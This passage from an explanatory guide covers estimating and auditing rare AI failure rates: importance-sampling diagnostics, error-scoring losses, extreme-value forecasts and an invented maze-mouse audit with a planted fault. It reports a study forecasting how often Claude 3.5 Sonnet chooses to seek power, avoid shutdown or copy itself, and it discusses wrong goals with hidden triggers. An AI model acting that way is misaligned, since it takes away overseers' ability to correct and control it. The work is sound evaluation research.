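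An auditor who has seen some examples may also want to change the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues point out that their method can reuse its samples under the new definition, because every reply comes from the original model. A proposal trained for the old definition may almost never produce the failures that the new definition adds.

### Repeated runs and weights

Repeating a search measures its random variation but may not reveal a consistent error. Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times on each of 264 combinations of token, model and input distribution, including some that the method had badly underestimated before. The five estimates typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Random variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in those errors.

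For importance sampling, the auditor should also ask for the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight, and for the effective sample size among the failures. If one run supplies half the estimate, the claim isn't ready to accept. When half the runs come from the reference distribution, the average weight over all runs should be close to 1, so an average of 0.7 in a large sample would suggest a mistake in calculating the densities.

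Bad weights are a reason to reject an estimate, but good weights aren't enough to accept it, because the sample may still have missed a kind of failure. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* identifies finding a diagnostic for problems that need an impractically large sample as future work.

### How to score an estimator

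A developer may defend an estimate by citing the method's accuracy on events with known probabilities. That accuracy depends on how the errors are scored.

A common measure is relative squared error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)², where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. An underestimate has a squared error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times too high has a squared error of 9,801. A useless method that always returned zero would therefore score 1, better than an otherwise excellent method that was 100 times too high once in a thousand runs, which would score about 10. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the estimates for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst of all and mostly too low, yet that token showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling by relative squared error.

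Log error, |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, is the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. It is undefined when the estimate is zero, but dropping the zeros would leave out the method's worst failures. Yang and colleagues count a zero as an infinite error and report the 95th percentile of the errors. A value of 1 means at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. By the rule of three, plain sampling reaches this standard after about 3/p runs.

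This measure doesn't reflect how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. It also can't rank two methods that both return zero more than 5% of the time, because both score infinity.

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman loss stays finite at zero and lets the tester decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate:

loss = p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂.

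The integral grows as the estimate moves away from the truth in either direction. A larger α makes underestimates more costly, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With γ = 0, the same relative error costs about the same at any probability, while a positive γ gives rarer events more weight. The table shows the cost of a tenfold error when γ = 0 and ε is negligible:

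| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Comparing methods |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | Overseeing a product |
| 4 | 0.16 | 284 | Auditing catastrophic risks |

The choice of α can change which method ranks first. On the one-layer model with α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method had an average loss of 17, compared with 67 for quadratic logit decomposition. With α = 2, the same estimates gave losses of 670 for splitting and 8 for decomposition. The splitting method's lead at α = 1.5 also became less consistent across models when they left out tokens that occurred too rarely to measure reliably.

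The choice of ε matters for methods that often return zero. With α = 1.5 and the paper's ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty for a zero estimate is about 30 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. Testers should fix all three settings before they see the results.

### When overestimating is safer

Overestimating is safer than underestimating if a false alarm only leads to more testing but a missed failure could do irreversible damage. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. At α = 4, one tenfold underestimate carries the same penalty as about 1,750 tenfold overestimates.

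Overestimates are less safe for comparing agents. If the estimate of the old agent's failure rate is ten times too high, a worse new agent can look like an improvement. False alarms also take reviewers' time away from real failures.

A tester can't count on a method to keep overestimating. Quadratic logit decomposition usually overestimates, but on one set of inputs to the two-layer model, its average loss was about 14,600 at α = 2. An estimate 100,000 times too high has a loss of only about 10.5 at that setting, so the large average must have come from severe underestimates. It's better to report the best estimate and a separate upper bound than to rely on a method's usual bias.

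### From a probability to expected failures

The expected number of failures is the failure probability times the number of runs, so a probability of 10⁻⁷ per run gives 100 failures a day at 10⁹ runs a day. With 128 samples per estimate, Yang and colleagues' method had a 95th-percentile error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude for GPT-2 events rarer than 10⁻⁷. An error of that size in either direction would change the forecast to roughly 6 or 1,600 failures a day. This may be accurate enough for a developer who can handle 5,000 failures a day, but not for one who can handle only 50.

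The unit of an estimated rate also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. If it occurred once in a million conversations instead, and each conversation contained ten messages, it would occur about 250 times a day.

The expected number of failures is close to the chance of at least one failure only when that number is small. Angell and colleagues treat the two as equal in an example with a million queries a day and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per query. The expected number is one failure a day, but if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%.

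Failures from a wrong goal may not be independent. An average of 100 failures a day could mean none for 99 days and then 10,000 on the day a software update puts many agents in the same unfamiliar situation. A response team prepared for 100 a day would be overwhelmed.

### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

A developer who has tested a thousand queries may want to know the worst that could happen in a hundred thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows, and they estimate how fast using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values.

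They convert each elicitation probability e into a score ψ = −ln(−ln e). For high scores, they assume a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast for the highest score among n queries:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

This means that −log₁₀ e shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the forecast is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, −log₁₀ e falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest elicitation probability should be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

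They used the same line to forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability and how likely a deployment was to produce at least one bad reply. Their main tests used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

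The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An auditor should therefore not treat "usually within a factor of ten" as a limit on the error.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under 100,000 system prompts. In tests where no prompt had yet made the unwanted choice more likely than not, forecasts of that choice's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. This experiment is closer to testing for a wrong goal, but the model was answering synthetic multiple-choice questions and might act differently in a real task.

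The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It was tested on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. It also needs elicitation probabilities that rise gradually toward the worst query. A mouse that always acts the same way in a given maze has a failure probability of 0 or 1 in each maze, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The same problem arises when a wrong goal has a sharp trigger that no test query contains.

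### An invented audit

Suppose an audit is checking a developer's claim that a maze mouse fails in at most five levels per million. The level generator puts the cheese in the top left corner, except in one level in 100,000, where it picks another reachable square at random. The mouse always acts the same way in the same level.

The auditor counts a failure when the mouse goes to a square at least five steps away, by a route no longer than 1.5 times the shortest one, and stays there without ever collecting a reachable piece of cheese. The limit on route length excludes a mouse that gets lost. The definition doesn't mention the corner, so it also covers wrong goals that the auditor hasn't thought of. The reference distribution is the generator's usual mix of levels.

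The auditor tests 1,000 levels with the cheese out of place and 1,000 ordinary ones. The mouse fails in 380 of the first group and none of the second. Multiplying 38% by the known share of levels with the cheese out of place, 10⁻⁵, gives an estimated failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶.

To compare with plain sampling, the auditor raises the share of misplaced cheese to 1% and draws 40,000 levels. The steered result predicts 152 failures, and the mouse fails 147 times. A second search, which concentrates on levels with cheese near the mouse's usual route and corrects for this with importance weights, gives a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

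A colleague then alters a copy of the mouse so that it heads for the bottom right corner in one in a million ordinary levels. Repeating the original 2,000-level test on this copy doesn't reveal the change, and had only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The test is accurate for levels with misplaced cheese, but the auditor can learn very little from it about rare failures in ordinary levels.

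The auditor therefore draws five million levels from the unaltered generator. About 50 have misplaced cheese, and the original mouse fails in 21 of those and in none of the ordinary levels. The altered copy fails in four ordinary levels, so this larger test can detect the planted fault.

With 97.5% confidence in each bound, misplaced cheese causes at most 4.1 failures per million levels and ordinary levels add at most 0.74. The total is below 4.9 per million with at least 95% confidence, so the auditor accepts the claim. The five million plain levels alone would support a bound of only about 6 per million, and plain sampling would probably have needed ten million levels to confirm the claim. Steering roughly halved the work. The reduction would have been much larger if the auditor had not also needed plain sampling to look for unexpected failures.

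The auditor's final statement is:

> This mouse fails on about 3.8 per million levels from the training generator, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9 per million. In all the failures found, the cheese was outside the corner. The mouse fails on 38% of such levels, so its overall failure rate will be higher wherever they are more common.

### What a report should state

A report should define the event precisely enough for someone else to score the same runs, including how to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. If a judge labels the failures, the report should also state how many of the flagged runs a more reliable check confirmed.

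The reference distribution needs the same care. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often twelve language models give extremely long or repetitive replies. They generate prompts by mapping random numbers to tokens, using the geometry of another model's vocabulary. The estimates vary substantially with the model that supplies the vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues present them as controlled comparisons and warn against reading them as rates in actual use. A report on real conversations should similarly state when they took place and which kinds of use it left out.

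Readers also need to know which version of the simulator the tester used and how the simulator's failure rates compare with those in real use, if anyone has measured them. The report should describe the importance function and explain why the tester chose it. It should also list abandoned searches, since a developer who ran ten searches and reported only the lowest estimate would mislead readers.

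The tester should list which features the search could change, over what ranges, and which stayed fixed, so that readers can see which situations the search could not reach. In the maze audit, the steered search changed the position of the cheese but not the size of the maze.

Finally, the report should give the number of plain runs, the number of failures among them and the upper bound they support. This bound doesn't depend on the importance function or on a complete list of failure regions. Suppose a developer claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and has a million plain runs with no failures. Those runs alone support an upper bound of only 3 × 10⁻⁶. The claimed probability is 30 times lower than that, and the difference depends on the steered search having looked in the right places.
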